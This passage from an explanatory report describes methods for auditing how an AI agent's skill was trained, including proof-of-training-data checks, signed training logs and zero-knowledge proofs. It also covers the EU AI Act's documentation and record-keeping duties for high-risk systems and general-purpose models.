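The company writes this record about itself, so an auditor needs a way to check that the 310 recordings turned checkpoint A into checkpoint B. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a procedure for this, called a proof of training data. The developer gives the auditor a transcript of the training, with the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved along the way. The auditor then tests whether the transcript could be genuine.

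The most direct test is to repeat part of the training. The auditor starts from saved checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the data that the developer claims to have used next, and compares the result $\hat W_i$ with the developer's next checkpoint $W_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}.$$

The error is the distance between the two versions' final weights, divided by the average distance they moved. If both moved 10 units and ended up 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. With ordinary software, small differences between computers prevent an exact match, so the auditor has to allow some error.

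A cheaper test uses the fact that a model briefly fits the examples it has just seen better than it fits similar new ones. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, the researchers measure

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d.$$

If the developer used $d$ between two checkpoints, $M$ should usually jump at the second one. The auditor can check this by running the model on about 1% of the examples, without training it.

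Neither test would help much if the developer could choose the data order, because some order might make a false dataset produce the real weights. Choi and colleagues therefore derive the random seed from hashes of all the training examples. Changing one character in any example changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the data order. Fine-tuning a skill starts from an existing checkpoint, so only the data order would depend on the seed.

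The researchers tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and on public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The tests exposed transcripts that joined two training runs and transcripts with invented checkpoints in the middle. Running the new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated training.

Hidden extra data is harder to detect. The auditor can't use the memorization test to find an example that the developer left out of the transcript, because the auditor doesn't know to look for it. Repeating the right part of the training can reveal the extra data, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount in a few places would escape detection. This is a serious gap for skill records, because a few dozen examples of careless code review might be enough to weaken a skill. The auditor also needs suitable hardware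 and access to the developer's data, weights and code.

The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can derive a seed from rollouts that don't exist yet. It therefore can't verify skills trained with SKILL0, SKILLC or SIRI.

Training a skill by supervised fine-tuning can be short enough for an auditor to repeat in full. Choi and colleagues rejected this approach for large training runs because it would cost far too much. But the invented code-review job has only 60 steps, and Liu, He and colleagues trained a real household skill into a model in 1.25 hours. With software that makes training exactly repeatable, the auditor's checkpoint should have the same hash as the developer's, and even one undeclared example would almost certainly make the hashes differ.

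A perfect match would show that the recordings the company supplied turn A into B, but not that the agent had version 1.1.0 in its context when it made them. To establish that, an independent party would have to receive the recordings, or at least their hashes, while the agent was producing them.

### Faster checks and cryptographic proofs

Recent methods try to reduce the auditor's work or the need to share confidential data. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the training software records fingerprints of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data, in a signed chain. It also repeats a random sample of updates to check that they follow the declared procedure. An outsider can later ask whether a particular example was in the training data, and in the fully open setting, the developer can also prove that an example was not. With this method, training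 a model with about 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

Random checks work less well for short training jobs. If the software repeats each update with probability $p$ and $k$ updates are false, the chance that the repeats miss all of them is $(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.01$, this is 0.7% for 500 false updates but 82% for 20. The fingerprints may still catch some of the updates that the repeats miss. A skill job with 60 steps is short enough for the software to repeat every step.

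The practical version also requires some trust, because a disguised program on the trainer's own computers produces the signatures. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy the program's behavior or modify it. That may be reasonable for the public research leaderboard they built, but a company with much to hide would have more reason to try to break the program, and it would have full control of the machines. In their design, a stronger but slower cryptographic system can replace the disguised program.

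Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in such a program. They let a developer prove that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the private data or weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) does this for every part of a LoRA training step. Proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). At that rate, proofs would take two to four hours for the 60-step code-review job and about three to six days for 2,000 steps of later fine-tuning. The real times could be much longer, because proving time grows with text length and agent recordings are often very long.

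These proofs cover the computation but not where the data came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) points out that an audit must also establish that the claimed data and settings are accurate. In *ZKPROV* (2025), an outside authority authenticates the dataset, and the proof then links the model to that dataset without revealing it. For a trained skill, an auditor could take the authority's role by signing the recordings as the agent produces them.

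In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to a set of weights, which prevents later substitutions. The auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on them under its training objective. The proof doesn't cover the training steps, and the time it takes doesn't depend on how long training took. In benchmarks that covered part of the computation, it took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

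This ties a test result to exact weights. The per-checkpoint test records also need that link, since a company could otherwise test one checkpoint and release another. It doesn't show which data the model learned from, and an auditor would still have to test separately how the model behaves as an agent.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has separate documentation duties for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. Annex III lists uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and other rules cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A code-review agent would not normally be high-risk, but it probably would be if its provider intended it for evaluating programmers' job performance, because Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

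| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Article 11: complete before the system goes on the market, then kept up to date | Article 53: kept up to date and given to authorities on request |
| Training data | Annex IV: where relevant, provenance, selection, labeling and cleaning | Annex XI: type and provenance, filtering, number of data points, how the provider obtained and selected them |
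| Changes | Annex IV: relevant changes over the system's lifecycle | no separate list of changes, but the documentation must stay current |
| Retention | Article 18: ten years after the system goes on the market | no period in Article 53 |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2025; models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 |

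Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). As of October 2026, the Act doesn't yet require providers of high-risk systems to keep the documentation described in Article 11.

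For high-risk systems, Annex IV also requires dated and signed test reports and an account of any pre-trained models the provider used. The ten-year rule covers this documentation but not the logs the system generates in operation. Under Article 19, providers must keep those logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A provider might therefore still have a description of the code-review skill years after deleting the logs of the agent's code reviews.

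Retention rules vary more for general-purpose models. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. Companies that sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years. Article 53 exempts many open-source models from the technical documentation requirements, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

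A company that trains a skill into someone else's model may not have these duties. Recital 109 limits a fine-tuner's obligations to the modification. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat the company as a provider of the modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training on 310 recordings would use a tiny fraction of that. If the result became part of a high-risk system, the provider of that system would still have to document it under Article 11.

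None of these articles or annexes requires a record for each skill, a hash of the skill document, or a link from each recording to a checkpoint. The closest requirement, in Annex IV, is to document "relevant changes made by the provider to the system through its lifecycle". A provider that trained 20 skills into a high-risk system would presumably have to describe that training and its data, but could probably do so in a few paragraphs about the whole training stage, without saying which recordings were used to train which skill.
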